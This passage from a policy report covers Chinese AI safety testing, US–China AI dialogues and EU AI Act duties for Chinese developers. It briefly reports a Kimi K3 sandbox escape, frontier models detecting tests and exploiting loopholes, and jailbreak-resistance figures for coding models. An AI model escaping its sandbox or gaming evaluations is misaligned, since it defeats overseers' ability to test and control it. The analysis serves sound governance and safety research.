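Of the three main testers, CAICT has the closest ties to companies. It launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and recruits participants with help from the AIIA. For the 2026 round, CAICT planned to test in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. Companies can show the certificates to their customers. Registration is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can stay away.

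The 2026 round has five categories, and ChinAI gives an example from each:

- Models: the security of coding models.
- Platforms: the trustworthiness of systems for developing large models.
- Applications: AI features on smartphones.
- AI used for security: agents that automate security work.
- Infrastructure: how much coding an AI system can do on its own.

CAICT's most relevant published test for severe risks covered 15 open-source coding models, nine of them from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT first released results in July 2025 and published them in full that November. It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

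The detailed results are more alarming than the overall rating of medium. People without expertise got working attack code from the models in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of advanced attempts to get round their safeguards, and resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to produce a malicious version of existing code. Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek could have used these results to decide what to fix first.

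Customers could make less use of the test results because, according to ChinAI, CAICT anonymises most of them. Each of the three companies had at least two models in the test, so going by the totals alone, both high-risk models could have come from any one of the companies.

CAICT also tests for problems that have little to do with severe risks. With Ant Group, it found that 6 per cent of R1's reasoning involved sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of content security risk. ChinAI reported that in another test, all 15 models made up information more than 10 per cent of the time.

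The subjects tested have changed repeatedly. The 2024 benchmark covered models' desire for power and hostility to humanity, but the results published in 2025 covered only made-up information and coding. Version 2.0, released in February 2026, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, along with agents and uses in sectors such as energy and finance. Concordia AI noted that CAICT's test categories for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these risks. The first results under the new version covered agents on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse harmful tasks.

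### Why loss of control ranked below data leaks

CAICT's November 2025 report bases its priorities on how severe a harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms already visible in current systems | High | High | Already in use | High |
| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
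| Loss of control of human-level or stronger AI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium to low |

This is a reasonable way to divide this year's inspection budget, because a regulator that spent all its money on hypothetical superintelligence would miss chatbots leaking patient records. It works less well for a danger that takes years to prepare for, because the technology counts as immature until shortly before the tests are needed. CAICT partly accepts this problem and recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

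Kimi K3's reported sandbox escape at AISI also casts some doubt on the estimate of low likelihood. Such an escape is far from humanity losing control of AI, but it is the kind of behaviour that CAICT's new category is meant to measure.

The report didn't cover biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had publicly stressed those risks. A developer that took its priorities only from this report would have good reason to test its coding models but little reason to test for biological misuse.

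### Chinese and foreign tests

CAICT found that Chinese and foreign testers use similar methods but test for different things. It says foreign testers concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers mostly check whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

That is a fair description of official testing, but research groups in China also study severe risks. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has its own benchmark, which *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides into 94 kinds of risk. Concordia AI's list of risks is close to the one in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AISI, which covers chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, and models' ability to act on their own.

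| Tester | Main subjects | How it reports results |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Coding, made-up information, agents on devices | Mostly without model names |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, AI research, self-replication | Risk zones |
| Concordia AI | Cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, loss of control | Scores and trends by model family |
| AISI (UK) | Cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, autonomy | Includes trends in the best performance so far |
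| CAISI (US) | Includes overall capability | A report on a named model |

The tests also differ in depth. AISI found that in 2025 models began completing cyber tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience, and that they now outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work. Many of Concordia's measurements come from public question sets, which are much cheaper to run on dozens of models but provide less evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve.

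This reliance on public tests gives foreign researchers a way to influence Chinese evaluations. One of Concordia's cyber tests comes from Meta, American researchers wrote MASK, and the Shanghai laboratory used British software. A researcher in California who publishes a good test of biological misuse may influence how Chinese testers judge DeepSeek without speaking to the company. A Chinese company would also find a bad score from Shanghai harder to dismiss as American propaganda than the same score from CAISI.

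### Leakage, selective participation and independence

If a public test's questions and answers leak into a model's training data, the model can score well without having improved. In safety testing, leakage can distort the results in either direction. A model that has seen the harmful prompts may refuse those but answer similar ones, so it looks safer than it is. If it has memorised the answers to a hacking test, it looks more dangerous than it is. Testers can keep their questions private, but then outsiders can't check them.

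Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly detect when they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests. A good score on a deception test may therefore mean only that the model detected the test.

Selective participation mainly affects CAICT. Even if it grades every model fairly, its results describe only the companies that chose to enter. Open-weight models avoid this bias because anyone can download and test them without permission, but only after release. Testing before release normally requires the developer's cooperation, which the developer can withdraw.

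None of the three main testers is fully independent of the industry. CAICT belongs to a ministry that promotes AI companies, and it organises the alliance those companies join. The Shanghai laboratory competes with some of the developers whose models it might test. Concordia AI publishes risk rankings of leading developers and has written guidance with Z.ai, one of China's best-known developers. These ties help the testers get access to engineers, but also give them reasons to soften their criticism.

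The problem also exists outside China. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute called outside reviews of AI companies' risk assessments "far from independent", although it credited Z.ai and xAI with sharing more about theirs. The China Media Project is more suspicious of China in particular, arguing that groups such as Concordia AI amplify the country's promises and regulations, which foreigners should judge against what they can observe. However, Concordia's own unflattering rankings are among the few things foreigners can observe.

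### Whether developers have responded

The best evidence of a response comes from Z.ai. Three of its staff helped write the November 2026 framework, which adopts the Shanghai framework's red lines. No major commercial developer in China had publicly endorsed them before. The document is guidance for open-weight developers in general, so it doesn't replace the company policy that Z.ai (then Zhipu) promised in Seoul. It also omits loss of control from its list of risks that open release makes worse, citing a lack of substantial evidence. That omission is debatable, because a developer can shut down a misbehaving model only on its own servers.

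The framework uses Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Selected security partners tested the model first, more users got access later, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework doesn't identify the partners or attribute the schedule to a result from CAICT, Concordia AI or the Shanghai laboratory, and its account comes partly from Z.ai staff.

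The falling risk indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax show that models can become safer from one version to the next. Concordia's monitor can't have caused the fall, because the indices had already fallen when Concordia launched it.

There is no public sign that Alibaba, Zhipu or DeepSeek has cited CAICT's coding results or said what it changed because of them. They may have fixed some of the flaws privately. CAICT could show whether they did by testing each company's next coding model the same way and publishing the old and new scores together, without naming anyone.

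## Scientist dialogues and official US–China talks

Scientists and diplomats are further from a company's engineers than testers are, but they can reach people testers rarely meet, such as an adviser to China's cabinet or a vice-premier. Supporters of the scientist dialogues describe four steps: Chinese and foreign scientists agree that a risk is serious, Chinese participants with official standing carry that view home, it enters policy, and companies follow. Singer and colleagues see the founding of CnAISDA, China's network of safety institutions, as an example of ideas from abroad spreading this way without a treaty.

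In official talks, the two presidents can reach an agreement quickly, but it has to pass through several ministries before a developer hears of it.

### Four statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are Track 2 meetings where senior Chinese and Western scientists discuss severe risks and sign a joint statement. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley), Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin (both Tsinghua University) convened the first meeting. The dialogues produced four statements between October 2023 and July 2025.

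| Meeting | Signatories included | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Governments should register the most capable models, and developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Bengio, Russell, Yao, Xue Lan, Peng Zhang of Zhipu | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers |
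| Venice, September 2024 | Bengio, Yao, Xue Lan | States should treat AI safety as a global public good, prepare together for emergencies and fund research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton | Developers should show before deployment that a model will stay under human control, and states should agree on red lines that outsiders can verify |

The Beijing red lines are the most useful of these demands to a developer, because each describes something a model should not do. But the signatories left tests for these behaviors to later research, so a company could agree that its models must not seek power and still not know what to measure.

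The participants agreed fairly easily, partly because the organisers invited people who already took the risks seriously. Five months before taking part in the first dialogue, Yi Zeng had signed an American nonprofit's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The IDAIS statements therefore show that some very senior Chinese scientists share their Western colleagues' fears, but not that most Chinese AI researchers do.

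Staff of Chinese developers have taken part, though the best-known Chinese participants are professors. Peng Zhang, Zhipu's chief executive, signed the Beijing statement. The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a state-backed institute that trains its own models, helped organise the Beijing meeting.

### Carrying the message home

The dialogues' Chinese participants are unusually well placed to pass ideas on. Yao, whom Xi Jinping has praised, and Xue, who advises the State Council, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Bengio and others. The article warned of large-scale misuse and an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Chinese officials would find it harder to dismiss these worries as foreign when two of the country's most respected experts share them.

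Ideas have also passed from Chinese scientists to Western ones, though accounts of the dialogues usually describe Western scientists briefing Chinese ones. In July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a paper, with Xue as lead drafter, that described AI safety as a global public good. The signatories in Venice used the same phrase two months later. A phrase that already has a Chinese source is easier for an official in Beijing to repeat.

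Scientific reports are another way for ideas from international exchanges to reach China. Three senior Chinese scientists, including Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin, helped oversee the first International AI Safety Report, which Concordia AI's Ng helped write. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited the report in an essay on relations with the United States and warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. This citation is better evidence of influence than a list of Chinese contributors, because it shows someone in Beijing's policy world using the report in their own argument.

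Zeng has also led a report for the World Internet Conference with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The conference began as an annual event that the CAC helped to run, so a foreign co-author's wording may reach people close to the regulator. But China also uses the conference to promote its own vision of internet governance, and a report for it has to be acceptable to the hosts.

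University and think-tank dialogues are less visible. Fu Ying's security studies centre at Tsinghua has discussed AI and national security with American think tanks for years. In a May 2026 article, its deputy director, Xiao Qian, argued that a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and that the two countries should work on narrow shared risks. She suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, and a way to communicate about incidents, since one side might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Four months later the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel. Her article may have helped, but the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also pushed for the channel in the preparatory talks, and hotlines are a familiar idea in diplomacy.

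### The case of CnAISDA

The best evidence that the dialogues affected Chinese institutions is Singer and colleagues' history of CnAISDA, which describes a small group of Chinese experts who had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. In 2023 members of this group began signing international statements, and after the Bletchley summit some of them wanted a Chinese safety institute. The panellists who backed the idea at BAAI's conference in June 2024 were responding to the American physicist Max Tegmark.

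The following month, the party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. An official in Jiangsu province then wrote in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, that China needed research on "frontier safety technology". In September Zeng showed the United Nations a slide with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which became CnAISDA's Chinese name. The document CnAISDA presented in Paris called for red lines, as the Beijing signatories had.

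The people involved, the order of events and some of the language all fit the claim that international contact mattered. Singer and colleagues also used interviews, so they did not have to infer everything from dates.

Other explanations also fit. The most important comes from Singer and colleagues themselves, who think the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. Ten jurisdictions had launched safety institutes by the Paris summit, and China would have looked absent without one. On this view, concerned scientists built CnAISDA, but the government let them because it wanted to take part in those discussions.

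Domestic causes also contributed. In 2021, two years before the first dialogue, a ministry advisory body had called for AI to stay under human control. Chinese researchers were producing their own surveys of alignment and tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse. DeepSeek's R1, released a few weeks before the Paris launch, gave the leadership a stronger reason to think about dangerous models made in China.

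The dialogues may therefore have changed the form and timing of China's response more than the beliefs behind it. The experts learned what safety institutes were, met the people who ran them and could tell officials that other countries had them. But Bletchley, an official summit, probably influenced that response more than any statement by scientists. Singer and colleagues left open whether CnAISDA's founders could turn their success into domestic policy.

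### Whether companies followed

Zhipu is the most direct test of whether the dialogues change a developer's safety practice, because its chief executive signed the red lines himself. His signature was not enough to get the company to adopt a safety framework.

There is slightly more support for a slower version of the chain. The Shanghai framework, which has its own red lines, came out sixteen months after the Beijing meeting. Z.ai engineers helped adapt it into guidance in November 2026, 32 months after their chief executive's signature. Nobody has shown that the later red lines came from the earlier ones, and Western developers had published thresholds before either. But success would look roughly like this, with a broad principle followed some years later by a testable version.

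The dialogues could shorten this delay by inviting the people who run evaluations and prepare releases. A release manager can say how long a test for self-replication would take and who would have to approve it, which a professor who can explain the danger may not know.

### Geneva and Lima

At a meeting near San Francisco in November 2023, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on AI between the United States and China, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα θα πραγματοποιήσουν κυβερνητικές συνομιλίες για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2023), a Greek report that cites Chinese state media. Delegations met in Geneva the following May.

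The meeting went badly because the two sides had come to discuss different things. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its chip export controls. A Chinese state radio report, relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, supports the claim about China's aims. It said Beijing had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.

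Asia Society disagrees with the first half of that account. It attributes the failure mainly to generalists from the White House and the two foreign ministries, and describes technical expertise as "sorely lacking". Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, so both accounts could be partly right if the experts attended but had little authority. Neither account suggests that China sent anyone who could have changed how a developer tests its models.

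In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's newsletter credits the Geneva dialogue with this agreement. Asia Society calls the agreement the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by mid-2026, and notes that the Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president.

The Lima understanding shows that official talks can produce a precise promise, but it is a poor model for influencing developers. Each president commands his country's nuclear forces and can carry out such a promise by giving an order. DeepSeek and Anthropic are private companies, so a similar promise about their models would need rules, inspectors and the companies' cooperation.

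### The 2026 dialogue

President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 ended a two-year gap. China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders would launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no agenda. Washington had issued no statement of its own when Asia Society published its analysis. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

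Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. The first round took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired it.

The two governments have placed the dialogue within their trade talks. This has an advantage over Geneva, because He and Bessent have far more authority than the officials who met there. But disputes over tariffs and the other issues under negotiation could also disrupt the discussions on safety. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua's security centre, told AFP that keeping disputes such as chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. Singer would also keep chips out of the dialogue and rejects any deal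 that trades them for safety commitments.

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that later in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to hold another round of talks in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would open. Neither side specified which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

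The Americans call the arrangement the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but the Chinese announcements kept the ordinary term for AI.

### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Before the trip, Bessent had raised expectations of an exchange on testing methods and a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

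AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an agreement reached at the meeting. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans to take part in any military decision involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. This would go well beyond the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the meeting included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what would count as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance.

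In broader published remarks, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. In his speech at the same summit, Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled.

United Daily News reported that officials had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November and that their teams were working on the agenda and participant list. It is unclear whether the round took place. The presidents' hour-long meeting in Shenzhen could not replace it, because it was too short for comparing testing methods.

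### How an agreement would reach a developer

An agreement between He Lifeng and Bessent would bind a developer such as Moonshot only after a Chinese ministry or regulator turned it into a requirement. Which body did so would depend on the subject. The table shows the most likely routes, judging from what each body already does.

| Subject of the agreement | Chinese body most likely to act | How it could reach a developer |
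|---|---|---|
| Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists | MOFCOM | Conditions on export licences, including those for open weights |
| Serious incidents | CAC, with TC260 | A duty to report, with a threshold |
| Testing methods | CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, through TC260 | A new or revised standard |
| Military decisions | The armed forces | Perhaps through military contracts |

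MOFCOM is the most direct channel because it takes part in the trade talks that include the AI dialogue and is also drafting the controls on model exports. Its warning about "non-state actors" resembles Bessent's description in May of the talks' purpose. This could mean the talks influenced the draft, but MOFCOM had begun consulting companies before the first round.

The incident channel would need more preparation. Paul Triolo told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other and employ technical staff to handle the reports. He suggested that an agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to focus on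 serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

Suppose an agent running on a Chinese company's servers breaks into an American hospital network. The company has to notice, which requires logs of what its agents do. Someone there has to recognise the break-in as more than an ordinary fault and report it to a regulator. If the regulator decides that the incident meets the threshold, it passes the report to the officials in charge of the channel, who contact the US government so that it can warn the hospital. The first two steps would change a developer's safety practice even if the channel were rarely used, because the company would need monitoring and a trained team.

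China already has part of this system. TC260 has incident guidelines, though they do not cover loss of control, and Zhipu has a stated policy of notifying a regulator. Neither would help much with downloaded copies of open-weight models.

A shared testing method would take longer to reach companies but could affect them more. Singer proposes that the two sides compare how they organise red teams, without revealing the prompts that extract sensitive data or sharing specialised biological knowledge. He wants American developers to help their government decide what is safe to discuss. Chinese developers could usefully do the same for Beijing, since officials might otherwise agree on a test that Chinese companies lack the staff or computing power to run.

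Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports exchanges on incident reporting, evaluation and red-teaming, provided they are mutual, but says China would reject a framework that the United States had defined alone. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models. Her views are not official policy, but they suggest that China would be more likely to accept a joint test than an American demand to withhold model weights.

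### The Entity List and visas

American export rules complicate contact with some of the Chinese organisations most involved in safety. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that American companies may not send controlled goods, software or technology to without a licence. The department added Zhipu in January 2025 and BAAI that March, saying they supported China's military modernisation. Someone from Zhipu had signed the Beijing red lines, and BAAI had helped organise the meeting that produced them.

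The listing still allows Americans to discuss published research with BAAI's staff, but sharing unpublished test software or technical advice may require a licence. A cautious university or company lawyer may therefore advise against meeting at all. Singer and colleagues expect the listing to create further barriers to working with CnAISDA's members. Other countries have more freedom. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, and Britain's AI Security Institute has approached Chinese organisations.

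The American government had reasons for the listings unrelated to safety research, and BAAI's technology could have military uses despite its interest in safety. But officials who want to influence Chinese safety practice should count the lost contact as a drawback of the listings.

American visa rules are a related problem. Since 2020 they have barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that Washington links to China's military. None of the four IDAIS meetings in the table took place in the United States, though the organisers may have chosen England, Italy and China for other reasons.

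### Mistrust and divided governments

Mistrust affects even the officials who run the talks. Bessent praised the military understanding, but in the same interview he argued that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had extended its chip restrictions to Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. A Chinese developer that loses computing power in the same week as a safety agreement has little reason to see the agreement as a shared project.

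Asia Society's analysis places more weight on bureaucracy, arguing that in both countries the people with authority are not the people who know how to test advanced models. Many Chinese bodies have a stake in frontier AI, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating severe risks.

The American side is also disorganized. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has the most expertise but cannot stop a release, and its agreements with companies are voluntary. The White House forced out CAISI's new head in April 2026, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI's job also includes assessing Chinese models, so Beijing may not see it as a neutral partner.

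Under an executive order issued that month, American security agencies will develop a secret benchmark to decide which models have dangerous cyber abilities. Secrecy may keep attackers from learning what the government considers dangerous, but it also prevents American negotiators from simply handing the test to their Chinese counterparts and proposing a common threshold.

Biological, nuclear and radiological risks may be easier to discuss, because neither government wants terrorists to acquire such weapons. The US Energy Department and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. Cybersecurity is more urgent but more sensitive, because each country accuses the other of hacking. Starting with biology would help fill the largest gap in Chinese developers' testing, though both sides would have to avoid sharing details of dangerous experiments.

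### Statements without changed practice

Critics argue that these dialogues let everyone look responsible without doing much. Jeffrey Prescott, in a commentary that Carnegie lists alongside Singer's, complained that Washington, Beijing and the AI industry had chosen "ceremony over action" at a Trump–Xi summit. His complaint has some support, since three years after Ditchley, no Chinese developer has publicly attributed a test, a safeguard or a delayed release to a scientists' statement or a meeting between governments.

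Talks can also do harm if they give the impression that someone is dealing with a problem. A company whose chief executive has signed a statement on red lines may face fewer questions about its lack of a safety framework.

Defenders of the talks reply that critics expect the wrong thing too soon. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials appeal more to US self-interest, arguing that the talks give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have gone about as far as relations allow, but still sees dialogue as a way to build confidence.

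Singer replies that the two sides can now have a conversation that was impossible in Geneva, because Chinese institutions have begun to test for extreme risks. He notes that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the Shanghai AI Laboratory's results similar to his own company's. The two sides could now compare methods, whereas in 2024 American experts would have had to persuade their Chinese counterparts that such tests were worth running.

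This is a good argument for continuing to talk, but most of it concerns what governments learn about each other, which may not make the next open-weight release any safer. The critics have no quicker way to reach a Chinese regulator. A fair test of the official dialogue would be whether its next rounds include people who run evaluations, and whether a Chinese standard or licence condition later contains something discussed there.

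## Foreign market rules and stock-exchange disclosure

A Chinese developer that wants foreign customers or investors has to follow foreign rules. Foreign officials make access to their market depend on a test, a document or a disclosure, so they don't have to convince the developer that severe risks matter. The developer decides whether the market is worth complying for. The European Union already has binding rules of this kind, while in the United States they were still proposals in August 2026.

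### What the AI Act asks of a Chinese developer

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations to train. The Act also covers free models. *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidelines by the law firm Freshfields, lists uploading a model to a public repository as one way of placing it on the market, provided the developer does so as part of a commercial activity.

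Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in MOFCOM's draft export controls. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the Act's threshold, but may argue that the model isn't as capable as the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the Act's threshold as having systemic risk.

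| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them | No | No | Yes |
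| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure from theft and misuse | No | No | Yes |

The open-source exemption spares a developer some paperwork but does not remove the safety duties for models with systemic risk. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. According to Freshfields, a developer loses the exemption if it allows only research use, charges commercial users or requires payment once the number of users passes a threshold. It may sell optional extras, and it may forbid uses that seriously threaten public safety, so it could ban weapons development in the licence and keep the exemption.

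### Kimi K3 as an example

Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model that Moonshot released in July 2026, and Moonshot has made it available to Europeans by putting the weights on Hugging Face. Only models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so K3 doesn't qualify for this grace period.

The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page makes it doubtful that K3 qualifies for the open-source exemption. A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group has revenue above $20 million over any 12 months. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The earlier Kimi K2 licence only required large products to display the model's name (Willison, 2026). The Commission has not publicly ruled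 on K3's licence, but a restriction based on the size of the user's business closely resembles those that its guidelines disqualify.

The exemption would matter little if K3 poses systemic risk, as it probably does. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about twice the EU's compute threshold, and K3 is one of the largest Chinese models. Moonshot would then have every duty in the table's last column, including red-teaming K3, documenting the results and reducing the risks it found. Because the weights are public, a serious assessment would also have to cover K3 without its safeguards.

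Moonshot couldn't easily pass these duties on to the people who modify K3. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Retraining a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes far less than that.

If Moonshot had no office or assets in Europe and ignored all of this, the Commission could demand information and, if the answers were inadequate, evaluate K3 itself. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German report on the Commission's powers, the Commission can require a developer to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

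Collecting that fine from a company in Beijing would be difficult. A representative in the EU would at least give officials someone to contact, but a developer that ignored the Act might never appoint one.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the prospective hosts for Moonshot's K3, would be easier to reach because all three have large European businesses. If the Commission ordered K3 off the market, they would probably not offer it in Europe, and Moonshot would lose its share of the revenue. To avoid that outcome, they might ask Moonshot for its risk assessment before signing a contract. None of this would remove copies that Europeans had already downloaded.

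### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Later that month, in its first regulatory move under the law, it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Such requests may lead to a formal investigation but do not mean a company has broken the law, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

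Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in an October interview that several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, but the coverage does not identify the Chinese companies, so outsiders can't tell which Chinese developers had to reply or whether they did.

It is also unclear which questions the Chinese companies had to answer. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that the safety questions covered security, independent evaluations and how developers monitor models after release.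 The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the Commission. A Chinese developer that received the copyright questions may not have had to answer any about severe risks.

TVN24 reports that the Commission's request included guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. Any company in the first group therefore received a description of a specific safety practice directly from a foreign regulator, which could fine it for an incomplete or misleading answer. Few other channels combine a clear message with a penalty.

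No Chinese developer had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice by early September 2026, according to the signatory list on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The list had 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter requires developers of models with systemic risk to write a safety framework, which Zhipu had already promised in Seoul to do.

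Chinese developers have so far declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, and Meta hasn't signed either, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, which takes more work and gives it less legal certainty. Chinese developers may have declined because they don't expect the European Commission to press them hard.

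The Commission can get some evidence without the developers' help. Its Joint Research Centre is testing Chinese open-weight models on its own computers and has not sought special access from their developers, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Politico reporting. The EU's cybersecurity agency is also experimenting with several Chinese models, and the two bodies are due to build a joint testing platform. Developers may find it harder to give vague answers about cyber risks to officials who have already run their models.

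### American proposals to test rather than ban

K3's release also started an argument in Washington about whether Americans should be allowed to use Chinese models. Officials accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5 (a practice called distillation), and Moonshot denied it. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), officials considered declaring a national emergency to restrict transactions, banning Chinese models from government systems, and having regulators send warning letters.

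The article proposes a safety test for every capable model, American or Chinese. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for signs that a model could escape human control. A model that passed could enter the American market, and the authorities could withdraw it if later tests found a flaw. One bill, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI run a network of approved auditors to do the testing. The article notes that Beijing could hardly object in principle, because its own registration rules apply to foreign and domestic developers alike.

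A rule like this would give a Chinese developer a clear reason to test for severe risks, because it could not sell to American customers without doing so. The developer would also know that its American competitors faced the same test.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author led AI diplomacy at the State Department, proposes a tougher three-stage plan. First, CAISI would regularly test Chinese models and publish the results, which the article estimates it could do on a total budget of $60 million a year. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would then turn the tests into voluntary standards that cloud companies and government buyers could write into contracts. Finally, the Commerce Department would use its powers over foreign technology to bar American companies from hosting models that fell short, or from sending data to developers'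 services in China.

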